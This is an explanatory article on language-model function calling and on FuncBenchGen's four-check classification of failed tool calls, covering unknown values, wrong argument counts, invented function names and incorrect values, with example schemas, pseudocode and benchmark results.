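# Classifying errors in language-model function calls: unknown variables, wrong argument counts, hallucinated function names and incorrect values

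## How a language model calls a function

Function calling lets a large language model, which on its own only produces text, use other programs, such as a hotel search, a company database or a mail server. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, define it as a model's ability to invoke external functions, application programming interfaces (APIs) or user-defined tools in response to a user's query. It is also called "tool calling" or "tool use". AI agents depend on it to take actions.

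Function calls fail in several ways that need different repairs. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduced FuncBenchGen, a program that generates artificial function-calling tasks, runs a model on them and uses fixed rules to sort each failed call into one of four classes. The rules use a log of everything the model did, so nobody has to read and label the failures.

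### The calling loop

Suppose a user asks for a guided tour near the Hotel Lumen in Paris on 12 May 2027. The application offers the model two functions. One, `find_hotel`, takes a hotel's name and city and returns an identifier for its location. The other, `search_tours`, takes a location identifier and a date and returns a list of tours.

Neither function runs inside the model. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model never receives the code of a function that the developer wrote. It receives a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the function, and later whatever the function returned. Here is a schema for the imaginary `search_tours`, in the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* documents:

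```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "search_tours",
  "description": "Lists guided tours near a location on one date.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Location identifier, as returned by find_hotel"
      },
      "date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Day of the tour, YYYY-MM-DD"
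      },
      "language": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["en", "fr", "de"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["location_id", "date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The function name is `search_tours`. It has three parameters, which are named slots for input, and each has a type. All three take strings, whereas a price would take a number. The `required` list contains the parameters that every call must include, so a call may leave out `language` but not `date`. The `enum` restricts `language` to three values, and the last line forbids any parameter that the schema does not list. OpenAI's format has no separate field for the output, so the developer has to put any information about the result in the descriptions.

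A call is much shorter:

```json
{
  "id": "call_2",
  "name": "search_tours",
  "arguments": {
    "location_id": "loc_4817",
    "date": "2027-05-12"
  }
}
```

An argument is the value a call gives to a parameter. In this call, `loc_4817` is the argument for `location_id`. Vendors format arguments slightly differently. OpenAI delivers them as a JSON string that the application must decode, while the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* puts them in a field named `input`.

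The program that receives the calls, checks them, runs the functions and returns the results is the executor. With it in place, the whole exchange runs as follows:

1. The application sends the model the user's request together with both schemas.
2. The model replies with a call to `find_hotel`, giving the name and city from the request.
3. The executor runs `find_hotel` and attaches the result, `loc_4817`, to the identifier of the call that asked for it.
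4. The application sends everything back to the model: request, call and result.
5. The model, which now has `loc_4817` in its input, calls `search_tours`. The loop repeats until the model replies with an answer instead of a call.

The executor returns errors to the model the same way it returns results. If a call lacks a required parameter, the executor can return a message saying so, and Anthropic reports that its Claude models will then retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. An attempt at a task can therefore succeed even if it contains several failed calls.

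A trace is the executor's log of one such attempt. For the tour request it might look like this:

| Event | Call | Result | Values known afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | none | none | hotel name, city, date |
| Call 1 | `find_hotel(name="Hotel Lumen", city="Paris")` | `loc_4817` | the same, plus the location identifier |
| Call 2 | `search_tours(location_id="loc_4817", date="2027-05-12")` | two tours, with identifiers and end times | the same, plus the tour details |

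Any application that saves its messages already has the data for the call and result columns. The last column takes extra work because someone has to decide what counts as a value and update the list after every call. Maekawa and colleagues built an executor that logs these state changes along with the calls, arguments and returns. Two of the four error classes depend on these state changes.

### Single, parallel and multi-step calls

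Some requests need only one call, and the user's message contains every value for it. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of part of the Berkeley leaderboard, a user has a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The schema for `calc_binomial_probability` has three required parameters, and the model has to match three values from the message to them. The reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

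Parallel calls are several calls that the model issues in one turn, such as weather lookups for San Francisco and New York. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the application decides whether to run them at the same time or one after another, and returns all the results together in the next message. This works well when the calls are independent. If the model put `find_hotel` and `search_tours` in the same turn, it would have to write the `location_id` argument before the lookup had run, and with ordinary arguments it could only guess the value. Anthropic suggests that developers with this problem add a line to the prompt telling the model to batch only independent calls.

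In multi-step calling, the result of one call feeds the next, as in the tour example. That example is a shortened version of one that Maekawa and colleagues took from *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025). In the longer version, the user also wants a taxi an hour after the tour ends. The tour search needs the hotel's location and the taxi booking needs the tour's end time, so the order of the calls is largely fixed. Maekawa and colleagues draw such tasks as a dependency graph, a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from one function to another means that the second can use the first's output. The model isn't given the graph and has to infer it from the schemas.

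Real tasks mix the two patterns. The 1,000 tasks that Zhong and colleagues assembled from Booking.com functions average 3.26 steps and 5.07 calls each, because a step can contain several parallel calls. An error rate therefore depends on whether it is measured per call, per step or per task.

### Three ways to pass a result on

In a multi-step task, the model must pass the value `loc_4817` from one result to the next call. It can copy the value, write a label that stands for it, or write a program that holds it in a variable.

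A model usually passes a value to a function by copying it as text. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which presents a Python framework for agents, observes that most agent frameworks turn inputs and outputs into text at every interface. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) calls this "pass-by-copy", a term from programming. For example, the model reads `loc_4817` in the conversation and writes it out again in the function call. Real values can be much longer. One tour in the Booking.com data has the identifier `pr7jepixwlvr-private-guided-tour-orsay-museum-rare-languages`, and some flight and car-rental values approach 600 characters.

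When a copied value is wrong, the trace doesn't show where the value came from. If a call contains the wrong identifier `loc_4871`, for example, the model may have swapped two digits, copied another hotel's identifier, or made the whole string up. A program can search the earlier results for the same string. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) do this in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, as part of a tool that finds unnecessary calls in traces. If several earlier results contain the value, their program prefers the one that also contains something the user mentioned. This rule is sensible, but the origin it picks is still a guess.

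Symbolic labels let a model use the result of an earlier call without writing out its value. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) gives every call a label such as `$var_1`, so a later argument can be written as `$var_1.result$`. The executor fills in the actual value when it reaches that argument. One NESTFUL problem asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side. The solution is a chain of four calls that compute the area of the square, divide it by 2, divide by pi and take the square root. Each call after the first refers to the label of the one before, and the executor arrives at 1.3564. The model writes the entire chain before any call runs. Because each reference has to name a field of a result, NESTFUL's schemas describe outputs as well as inputs.

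A wrong label is more informative than a wrong string because it names its source. If a label in a `search_tours` call refers to a call that does not exist, or to the restaurant search instead of the hotel search, the mistake is visible in the call itself. Labels also eliminate digit swaps in copied results, since the model no longer copies the results. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) lists references to the wrong intermediate variable among the errors possible in NESTFUL tasks, along with wrong functions, wrong arguments, omitted calls and wrong order.

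Labels also have limits. In the version that Kovalenko and Redchych use, a reference can only select a field of an earlier result. It can select the first tour in a list, but the model has to see the list to choose the tour that suits the user best. Models also need to learn the notation. As far as Basu and colleagues knew, none of the 18 open models they tested had been trained on the notation, so they included worked examples in every prompt. Kovalenko and Redchych found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, never used references before they trained it to, even though the prompt offered the option.

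Program code is the most flexible of the three. CodeAct, an approach that several later systems build on, drops the structured call format and lets the model write Python in which the tools are ordinary functions. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a commercial version. For the tour request the model might write:

```python
hotel = json.loads(await find_hotel(
    {"name": "Hotel Lumen", "city": "Paris"}))
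tours = json.loads(await search_tours(
    {"location_id": hotel["location_id"], "date": "2027-05-12"}))
print(tours)
```

The script runs in an isolated container and pauses at each tool call until the application supplies the result. The location identifier goes into the variable `hotel`, not into the model's input, which receives only what the script prints at the end.

Here the evidence has two parts. The first is the script and the interpreter's messages, which show how the values moved. If the model uses `hotel` before assigning it, Python stops with an error that names the variable. If the model picks an existing but wrong field, such as `hotel["city_id"]`, the script runs without an error, but a reader can see the mistake in the source. The second part is the list of calls the script made, each tagged with the code run it came from. In that list, plain values have already replaced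 the variables, so an executor that logs only the calls records the same bare strings as in copying.

### Why a success rate is not enough

Benchmarks commonly report the share of tasks a model completes, often with no partial credit. In *PluginEval* (2026), for example, a request that needs tools counts as a success only if the model calls every required tool with every argument correct. A missing call and a mistyped date both score zero, although the developer would fix them in different places.

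The success rate also depends on the length of the task. A model that got each call right 95% of the time, independently and without retries, would finish 77% of five-call tasks and 36% of twenty-call tasks. Maekawa and colleagues measured a steeper fall for GPT-5, the strongest model in their 2025 tests, from 72.5% with five required functions to 38.2% with ten and 15.0% with twenty. These rates alone don't show which kind of mistake was responsible.

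Two models can also get similar scores but fail in different ways. With ten required functions, Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 14.4% of tasks and Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 13.8%. In failed attempts, Pro kept calling functions, averaging 13.2 calls, while Flash averaged 1.3 and mostly stopped after a call or two, which leaves very few failed calls to classify. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found a similar split in tests with unreliable tools. In 48.6% of failed attempts, the model kept calling tools after an error without recovering, and in 26.7% it stopped early or returned an invalid answer. Models with similar accuracy differed in their mix of these failures. *ToolFailBench* (2026) criticizes the usual scores more generally because they "do not show why a tool-using model failed".

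A call can run without an error message and still do the wrong thing, so counting such calls is no substitute for checking whether they are correct. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, only four of Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 calls produced an observed API failure, but its pass rate on whole tasks was much lower than the share of calls that ran without one. Similarly, if `loc_4871` happens to be a real place, `search_tours` will return real tours there, even if it is on the wrong side of Paris for the user.

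FuncBenchGen therefore classifies the failed calls themselves, by running four checks on each call in a fixed order. The tour example can supply a case for each class:

- A hallucinated function name is a call to a function that is not in the list given to the model, such as `search_excursions`.
- A wrong argument count means that the call has more or fewer arguments than the schema allows, as when `search_tours` arrives without a date.
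- An unknown-variable error is a call that needs a value which no earlier call or initial input has supplied, such as a tour search that comes before the hotel lookup.
- An incorrect-value error is a call that gives the wrong value for a variable whose value is already established, such as `loc_4871` after `find_hotel` has returned `loc_4817`.

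## An executor that sorts errors with four ordered checks

To tell an unknown value from an incorrect one, an executor must know which value each argument should have held and whether the model could have had that value by then. For a travel company's real functions, someone would have to work both out by hand. FuncBenchGen avoids this by generating its own tasks, so the program that writes the functions also has every correct value and dependency. *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use*, a Megagon Labs post from the group that built the framework, attributes the design partly to the difficulty of separating errors in multi-step reasoning from mistakes in execution or state tracking in many existing benchmarks.

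### Building a task

The generator takes four numbers: how many functions the solution requires, how deep their dependencies go, how many connected distractors to add, and how many disconnected ones. A distractor is a function the solution doesn't need. A connected distractor accepts the output of a required function, while a disconnected one has no link to any required function.

Maekawa and colleagues build the dependency graph in this order:

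1. The generator lays down a chain of required functions, each feeding the next. The last one computes the target, which is the number the model has to report. Depth counts the arrows in the chain, so a chain of depth 2 has three functions.
2. If the task needs more required functions, the generator adds them one at a time, each as a new input to a function already in the graph. It discards any addition that would exceed the chosen depth and tries again.
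3. For variety, it draws extra arrows between required functions at random, up to twice as many as there are required functions, and never lets them form a cycle.
4. It attaches each connected distractor to a randomly chosen required function. It adds the disconnected distractors separately and may draw a few arrows among them, at most half as many as there are disconnected distractors.

Depth changes how a task's functions are connected but not how many there are. With five required functions and a depth of 1, four functions feed directly into the fifth. With a depth of 4, the five functions form a single chain.

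The construction also determines which calls are useful. Every required function is on a path to the target, so the model can't skip any of them. Arrows go from required functions to connected distractors, never the other way, so a distractor's output can't contribute to the solution.

Next, the generator turns each function in the graph into a schema. It gives functions random names, such as `func_yep`, and variables random strings. Because the program generates all this at test time, no model can have seen the task in its training data. Random names also prevent a model from guessing what a function does from its name, as it could with `find_hotel`.

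Each variable has a type and a subtype so that the model can tell which output fits which input. An output fits an input if both match. Many unrelated variables can share a type, but a subtype belongs to only one variable. In an example from Maekawa and colleagues, many functions could accept an `Employee`, but a function that counts the people someone manages needs an `Employee` whose subtype is `Manager`. They observed that using the same variable name for an output and its matching input made the problem too easy. Shared names are also unrealistic, since two real functions rarely use the same name for the same thing. The initial inputs are an exception, because the user's prompt lists them by name and the model matches them to parameters by name.

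These types appear only in the descriptions. In the machine-readable part of the sample schema, the parameter is an integer. Each variable's value is a random three-digit integer, so an ordinary schema validator would accept any variable's value in any slot.

### A task with four functions

Here is a small invented task with three required functions, a depth of 2 and one connected distractor, `func_bim`. In the prompt, the user gives `wosk = 314` and asks for the value of `zefi`.

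| Function | Parameters | Where the arguments come from | Expected arguments | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `func_kel` | `wosk` | the prompt | 314 | 527 |
| `func_tov` | `mibe` | `func_kel` | 527 | 190 |
| `func_ruz` | `hane`, `jolt` | `func_kel`, `func_tov` | 527, 190 | 645, the value of `zefi` |
| `func_bim` | `senk` | `func_kel` | 527 | 738 |

The model receives the prompt and the four schemas. It doesn't receive the last three columns of the table. The schema of `func_tov` would look like this:

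```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "func_tov",
    "description": "Processes variable mibe (type_gan with subtype_lor) to produce variable cuth (type_fex with subtype_ruk)",
    "strict": true,
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"mibe": {"type": "integer"}},
      "required": ["mibe"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  }
}
```

A model can solve the task by working backwards. The description of `func_ruz` shows that it produces `zefi`. Its two parameters match the outputs of `func_kel` and `func_tov` in type and subtype. `func_tov` in turn needs the output of `func_kel`, and `func_kel` needs only `wosk`, which is in the prompt. The model can then make three calls:

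```
func_kel(wosk=314)            -> 527
func_tov(mibe=527)            -> 190
func_ruz(hane=527, jolt=190)  -> 645
```

The generator drew 527 and 190 at random, so no formula turns the first into the second. Each function returns its true output only if every argument equals its expected value. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number. Maekawa and colleagues chose this behaviour to imitate real interfaces that fail silently or respond unhelpfully when a parameter is invalid.

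A small slip therefore does as much damage as a large one. If the model swaps two digits and calls `func_tov(mibe=572)`, it might get back 406, which looks just as plausible as 190. It then passes 406 to `func_ruz`, gets another random number and reports that as the answer. No result here looks odd, whereas a model that got a negative number for the area of a poster could notice the mistake.

The model may make several calls in one round. When it stops making calls, the program reads the answer from its final message. The experiments cap calls at twice the minimum number, which would be six in this task. Guessing is very unlikely to succeed under that cap because there are 900 three-digit numbers.

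### The checks in order

To each call in its log the executor applies four checks, which Maekawa and colleagues call name resolution, schema conformance, dataflow availability and value consistency. They don't list the data behind each check, but the definitions of the classes imply it:

| Check | Data it uses | Class if the call fails |
|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | the function name in the call; the list of functions given to the model | Function Not Found |
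| Schema conformance | the arguments in the call; the function's schema | Wrong Number of Inputs |
| Dataflow availability | the dependency graph; the initial inputs; the results of earlier calls | Value Not Yet Known |
| Value consistency | the arguments in the call; the correct value for each parameter | Incorrect Value |

The name resolution and schema conformance checks use only information that the model also has, while the dataflow availability and value consistency checks depend on the graph and the correct values, which the model never receives.

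Since Maekawa and colleagues define the checks in words, the following pseudocode is a reconstruction:

```
classify(call):

    # name resolution
    if call.name is not in function_list:
        return "Function Not Found"

    schema = function_list[call.name]

    # schema conformance
    if count(call.arguments) != count(schema.parameters):
        return "Wrong Number of Inputs"

    # dataflow availability
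    for each parameter in schema.parameters:
        if source(parameter) is not in known_variables:
            return "Value Not Yet Known"

    # value consistency
    for each parameter in schema.parameters:
        if call.arguments[parameter] != true_value[source(parameter)]:
            return "Incorrect Value"

    return "no error"
```

Here `source(parameter)` is the variable that should fill the parameter, either an initial input or another function's output. The set `known_variables` starts with the initial inputs and gains an entry whenever a function returns a value. The argument count must match exactly because these functions have no optional parameters.

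Now suppose the model has made one correct call, `func_kel(wosk=314)`, and received 527. The executor has two known variables, with the values 314 and 527. Each of the following four calls would be a mistake at this point, and each fails a different check:

| Next call | What is wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `func_tob(mibe=527)` | The list contains `func_tov` but no `func_tob`. | Function Not Found |
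| `func_ruz(hane=527)` | The schema has two parameters, and the call has one argument. | Wrong Number of Inputs |
| `func_ruz(hane=527, jolt=314)` | `jolt` needs the output of `func_tov`, which the model hasn't called. | Value Not Yet Known |
| `func_tov(mibe=572)` | `mibe` needs the output of `func_kel`, which is 527. | Incorrect Value |

The arguments in all four calls are literal integers, so `jolt=314` doesn't show why the model chose that number. The pseudocode assigns the class without determining why, by looking up which variable `jolt` needs and finding that no value for it exists yet.

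Some calls have two faults. In `func_ruz(hane=572, jolt=314)`, the model has swapped two digits in a value it already had and has also filled in a value it couldn't have known yet. The executor stops at the first check that fails, so it records only Value Not Yet Known, and the swapped digits don't appear in the error counts. If a developer then made the model call `func_tov` first, the swap could look like a new problem.

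Part of the order is unavoidable. The executor can't count arguments against a schema until it has found the function, and it makes little sense to check whether a model miscopied a value it never received. However, this second constraint applies only within a single parameter. In the call with two faults, the executor could fully check `hane` before `jolt`, and it would then record Incorrect Value. Checking the whole call for unavailable values first gives missing values priority over miscopied ones. This must shift the totals towards Value Not Yet Known, although the published counts don't show how often the two faults occur together.

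### Unknown or incorrect?

The distinction between these two classes matters most because nearly all the errors that Maekawa and colleagues counted belong to one or the other. Their definitions leave several decisions open.

They define Value Not Yet Known as the use of a variable whose value "has not been established" by an earlier call or an initial input. Incorrect Value is the use of "a variable with an incorrect value, which has been established" in one of those ways. But a model writes a number and never says which variable it is using. The executor needs a rule for getting from the number to the variable, and the authors don't state one. At least three rules would fit the wording:

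- **Any result counts.** The executor looks up which variable the parameter needs. If any value has come back for that variable, even a wrong one, the variable is known. This is the rule in the pseudocode.
- **Only true results count.** The executor looks up the variable in the same way but treats it as known only if its true value has come back.
- **Search for the number.** The executor looks for the number itself among the values the model has seen. If the number appears nowhere, the value is unknown. If it appears but is the wrong one for this parameter, the value is incorrect.

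The rules give different results even for simple calls. In the first two rows below, the model has so far made only the correct call to `func_kel`. In the last row, it has also called `func_tov(mibe=572)` and received the random number 406, which it now copies exactly.

| Call | Any result counts | Only true results count | Search for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| `func_tov(mibe=572)` | Incorrect Value | Incorrect Value | Value Not Yet Known |
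| `func_ruz(hane=527, jolt=314)` | Value Not Yet Known | Value Not Yet Known | Incorrect Value |
| `func_ruz(hane=527, jolt=406)` | Incorrect Value | Value Not Yet Known | Incorrect Value |

The evidence favours the rule that any returned value, right or wrong, makes a variable known. Both definitions refer to variables, which suggests that the executor starts from the parameter and not from the number. Maekawa and colleagues also tested a reminder that lists the known values after each call, and the list included wrong values from faulty calls. So at least that part of the program treated a variable as known once a call had returned any value for it. This is an inference, though, and the choice of rule affects the main result, because Value Not Yet Known made up at least two thirds of the errors for every model tested and some of those errors would change class under another rule.

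An executor that searched the log for the number also couldn't tell which variable it came from if two variables had the same value. The largest tasks in the main experiments have 20 required functions and 40 distractors, so at least 61 variables share 900 possible values. If the generator draws the values independently, the chance that at least two variables have the same value is about seven in eight. Matching values cause much less trouble for an executor that starts from the parameter, because it misses a mix-up only if the wrong variable happens to have the right value. The chance of that is 1 in 900 for any given pair.

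When the model makes several calls in one round, the recorded error can depend on when the executor updates its known variables. Suppose that after `func_kel` the model issues `func_tov(mibe=527)` and `func_ruz(hane=527, jolt=314)` together. If the executor updates after every call, it will already have the result of `func_tov`, 190, when it checks `func_ruz`, and it will record Incorrect Value. If it updates only at the end of the round, it will record Value Not Yet Known. Updating at the end better matches the information available to the model, which receives results only between rounds. Maekawa and colleagues don't specify which they do.

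The paper also doesn't fully explain what the model is told about its errors. After a call with a wrong value, the function returns a random number, so the model apparently gets an ordinary-looking result. But a function that doesn't exist can't return anything, and the paper doesn't describe what the executor sends back when the model calls one or passes the wrong number of arguments. The paper prints one full attempt with the errors noted beneath the output values, but the caption doesn't make clear whether the model saw those notes or they were added for the reader.

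This affects how to read the error counts, because one mistake in a long chain could account for several recorded errors. A model that gets the message "value not yet known" can go back and call the missing function, which leaves one error in the log. But if the model gets 406, nothing prompts it to go back. It will probably pass 406 on, and every later function that depends on it will return another wrong number.

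### Do the four checks cover everything?

Maekawa and colleagues designed the checks to be "minimal and collectively exhaustive". They offer no proof, but a short argument by cases is enough to show that the checks are exhaustive. Suppose a call doesn't return a function's true output. If its name isn't on the list, the error is Function Not Found. If the name is on the list but the number of arguments is wrong, the error is Wrong Number of Inputs. If the number is right and each argument has the right parameter name, at least one argument must differ from its expected value, since otherwise the function would have returned its true output. If the variable behind that argument has no known value, the call fails the availability check. Otherwise, it fails the value check.

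The argument depends on this world being simple. Each parameter has exactly one right value, which can be found by comparing integers. Each function has one output, and running it changes nothing except the information available to the model. Real functions often break these conditions. A tour search may accept dozens of dates, and a booking may succeed today but fail tomorrow because the last seat has been sold.

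The claim that the four checks are minimal is harder to defend, because each check is necessary only to produce its own class, which is true of any classification. Without the availability check, the call `func_ruz(hane=527, jolt=314)` would go on to the value check and fail there, because 314 isn't 190. The executor would still catch every faulty call, but would sort them into three classes instead of four. Checking whether the function returned its true output would be enough to detect errors. The availability check is still useful because a model that calls functions too early needs a different repair from one that miscopies numbers.

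Whether the checks are exhaustive also depends on what value consistency compares. The pseudocode compares each argument with the true value, but the name "value consistency" could equally mean that the argument must match the value in the log. Under that reading, `func_ruz(hane=527, jolt=406)` would pass all four checks if `func_tov` had returned 406, although the call produces a wrong number. The four classes would then miss every call that copies an earlier wrong result. The checks are exhaustive only if the executor compares arguments with the true values or treats a wrong result as if the value were still unknown.

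None of the error classes fits a misspelt parameter name. The call `func_tov(mibbe=527)` has the right number of arguments and the right value, but the schema names the parameter `mibe`. A full check of schema conformance would reject the call because `mibe` is missing and the schema forbids extra parameters, but the only class available for it is Wrong Number of Inputs. If the executor only counts arguments, the call passes to the later checks, and the outcome depends on the code. The program might find no value under `mibe` and report an unknown variable, read the arguments by position and find no error, or crash.

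Wrong types, which none of the four definitions mentions, cause a similar problem. The call `func_tov(mibe="527")` again has the right number of arguments, but it passes a string where the schema requires an integer. In Python, the string `"527"` and the integer `527` aren't equal, so a plain comparison would produce Incorrect Value even though the model copied the right digits. If the executor converts arguments to integers first, it will find no error.

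Both cases may have been rare or absent in the experiments. The sample schema sets `strict` to true, which makes OpenAI's interface force a model's arguments to fit the schema. Maekawa and colleagues also tested Gemini models through Gemini's own interface and Qwen3 through Hugging Face, and they don't report whether the option had the same effect there. The interface would be what prevents these mistakes, so a developer who used the four checks without that enforcement would need extra classes for them.

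A repeated call passes every check. If the model calls `func_kel(wosk=314)` a second time, it gets 527 again, and the only consequence is that it has used another of the six calls the cap allows. Outside this artificial world, a repeated call can be a serious mistake, since booking the same taxi twice may produce two taxis. The checks can't catch this because they test whether a call's arguments are right, not whether the call is still needed.

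The same is true of a valid call to a function that the task doesn't need. `func_bim(senk=527)` uses an existing function, the right number of arguments and a known, correct value, and it correctly returns 738. In the full attempt that Maekawa and colleagues print, green marks connected distractors and red marks failed calls, so they apparently don't count a call to a distractor as a failure in itself. That is consistent with their definitions, but connected distractors like `func_bim` hurt most models' success rates the most. Maekawa and colleagues suspect that models have trouble telling the relevant path from an irrelevant one when both use the same variables.

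Some of that damage can appear in the error counts later as a different type of error. Suppose the model mistakes 738 for the output it was looking for and calls `func_ruz(hane=527, jolt=738)`. The executor records Value Not Yet Known because the model still hasn't called `func_tov`. Someone has to look back through the trace to find out that a distractor supplied the number. If the model instead reports 738 as its final answer, the task fails without any faulty calls.

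## Function names that do not exist

Name resolution, the first of the four checks, looks up the called name in the list of functions that the application offered the model on that turn. This list can change during a conversation. A travel application might start with `find_hotel` and `search_tours` and add `book_taxi` only after the user has chosen a tour. A call to `book_taxi` would fail the check at the start of the conversation but pass later.

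### Four kinds of wrong name

Suppose the application offers `find_hotel`, `find_restaurant` and `search_tours`, and the user wants a guided tour. A model could choose a wrong name in four ways:

| Name in the call | What is wrong | Lookup | Data that identifies the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_excursions` | The model invented the name. | fails | the company's full catalogue, which contains no such function |
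| `searchTours` | The name is a near miss, a variant of `search_tours` in spelling or format. | fails | a measure of how similar two names are |
| `book_taxi` | The function is real, but the application didn't offer it on this turn. | fails | the full catalogue, or the lists from other turns |
| `find_restaurant` | The function is on the list but doesn't suit the request. | passes | a gold call or a judge |

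FuncBenchGen's class Function Not Found covers any name that fails the lookup. A developer would still want to separate near misses from invented names, because a near miss may only need a more tolerant comparison, while a call to an invented function such as `book_taxi` may mean that the application offered too few functions. Some names are hard to classify, however. `search_tour` is clearly a near miss, but `find_tours` could be either.

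A lookup doesn't catch a call to an existing function that is wrong for the user's request, because it checks only whether the name exists. To catch this error, an evaluator needs either a reference call to compare with the model's call, known as a gold call, or a judge, who can be a person or another language model. Comparing against a single gold call can be too strict, because if two functions could both do the job, one of them will be marked wrong.

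### What "hallucination" and "wrong name" cover

In 2023, Patil, Zhang and colleagues published an early definition of hallucination in function calls alongside Gorilla, a language model that writes calls to machine-learning libraries. They defined a hallucination as a call that matches no API in their reference database, and they counted incorrect use of a real API separately, as an error. Because they searched the whole database rather than a list of functions offered to the model for one turn, a real function missing from that list would not have counted as a hallucination.

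Later definitions are broader. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, apply "hallucination" to functions that don't exist, unsuitable functions, invalid arguments, missing arguments and answers that bypass the tool. *StateMirror* (2026) presents a detector for coding agents. More than 85% of the paper's confirmed "hallucinated tool calls" involved assumptions about the file system or about the names defined in a Python program. For example, an agent might use a shell tool to open a file that doesn't exist. This call would pass name resolution because the shell tool is on the list. The detector does a similar lookup, but it checks the command's assumptions against the live environment before the command runs.

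In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 1,024 tasks that follow patterns in real user logs. Their error table has a column headed "Wrong Name / Missing Info", which their discussion shortens to "Wrong Name", with values of 24.07% for Grok-4 and 8.02% for Gemini-2.0-Thinking. They interpret a high value as a tendency to select the wrong tool, so the column seems to record mainly unsuitable choices, not invented names. Without a formal definition, it could also include some invented names, or calls that the model made when it should have asked the user for more information.

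According to the *WildToolBench* project page, these percentages are shares of each model's errors, so they aren't rates per call either. The published accuracies imply that Grok-4 failed 511 tasks and Gemini-2.0-Thinking failed 399. The shares correspond to 123 and 32 of those failures, or 12.0% and 3.1% of all tasks. Yu and colleagues released the traces for every model, so anyone could run the lookup on them and count the invented names separately.

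### Naming habits from training

One proposed cause of invented names is habit. A model sees some naming conventions very often in its training text, and it may write a familiar name even when the list contains a different one. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, call this "schema misalignment". Their method, PA-Tool, leaves the model as it is and renames the functions to suit it:

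1. PA-Tool shows the model the description of a function and asks for a name. It does this 32 times, with some randomness in the output.
2. For each suggested name, it counts how many of the other suggestions are similar. Two names are similar if the number of single-character edits between them is at most 20% of the length of the longest suggestion. Lee and colleagues call this count "peakedness".
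3. It chooses the name with the highest count. If there is a tie, it takes the name closest to the one that the model produces without randomness.

Suppose a model, given the description of `search_tours`, suggested only the names `tour_search`, `tours_search`, `tour_searcher` and `find_guides`. The longest name has 13 characters, so two names count as similar if they differ by at most two edits. `tour_search` is similar to both `tours_search` and `tour_searcher`. Those two are similar only to `tour_search`, and `find_guides` is similar to none of the others. PA-Tool would therefore rename `search_tours` to `tour_search`. It renames parameters in the same way but doesn't change any descriptions.

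To see which mistakes the new names prevented, Lee and colleagues divided the wrong choices of Llama3.1-8B, a small open model, into three types:

| Error type | Meaning | Change with PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Schema misalignment | The model writes a plausible name that doesn't exist. | 80.0% fewer |
| Functional confusion | The model picks a real tool similar to the right one, such as `send_sms` for `send_email`. | 24.0% fewer |
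| Context understanding | The model picks a real tool unrelated to the request. | 18.8% fewer |

Of the three error types, only schema misalignment would fail an exact lookup of the function name. The other two cover unsuitable choices among functions that do exist. GPT-4.1-mini assigned all the labels, although the lookup could have identified the non-existent names without a judge.

The 80% reduction comes from MetaTool, a benchmark in which models pick tool names from a list. The reduction was smaller on the retail part of τ-Bench, where a model serves simulated customers over several turns. Schema misalignment errors there fell from 115 to 98, or about 15%. The share of tasks that Llama3.1-8B completed rose from 9.7% to 11.1%. Functions in τ-Bench already have conventional names such as `cancel_order`, which may be why renaming helped less.

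There is good evidence that small models rely heavily on names. RoTBench, another benchmark that Lee and colleagues used, has versions that change the tools' names but keep their descriptions. Llama3.1-8B chose the right tool in 58.1% of cases with the original names, 48.6% with the same names shuffled among the tools, 37.1% with small misspellings, and 31.9% with reversed or random strings. In some of the errors with misspelt names, the model may have "corrected" the spelling and so called a function that didn't exist, but Lee and colleagues don't break these errors down by type.

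Familiarity is a less certain explanation for PA-Tool's gains, because the new names are often also clearer. For example, PA-Tool renamed `Figlet` to `ascii_converter`. Three people with software experience compared the old and new names, preferring the new ones in about half of their responses and the old ones in about a tenth. On MetaTool tasks with similar tools, Llama3.1-8B scored 61.5% with the original names and 70.4% with its own PA-Tool names. It did nearly as well with names from human annotators (69.3%) and with names PA-Tool had generated for Qwen2.5-7B (69.6%), a model from a different family. Model-specific familiarity mattered more when no tool was suitable. In those cases, Llama3.1-8B scored 66.0% with its own names and 54.1% with Qwen's, although it scored 63.5% with the human names.

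Lee and colleagues also tried replacing each unlisted name with the most similar name on the list. On MetaTool, this rarely raised accuracy by more than one percentage point. They attribute the small effect to the difficulty of recovering the intended tool. If that's right, many of these failures are not just slight misspellings of listed names.

FuncBenchGen hardly tests whether models replace the provided function names with familiar ones, because names such as `func_tov` have no familiar equivalent. Function Not Found errors are rare there, but that is weak evidence of how often they occur in applications with ordinary names.

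### Similar tools and missing tools

Overlapping descriptions more plausibly lead a model to choose an unsuitable function than to invent a name. If two functions are both described as finding activities near a hotel, a model can pick the wrong one and still pass the lookup, because the function exists. Larger models have this problem too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75.6% on MetaTool's tasks with similar tools and 83.0% on its tasks about particular kinds of users.

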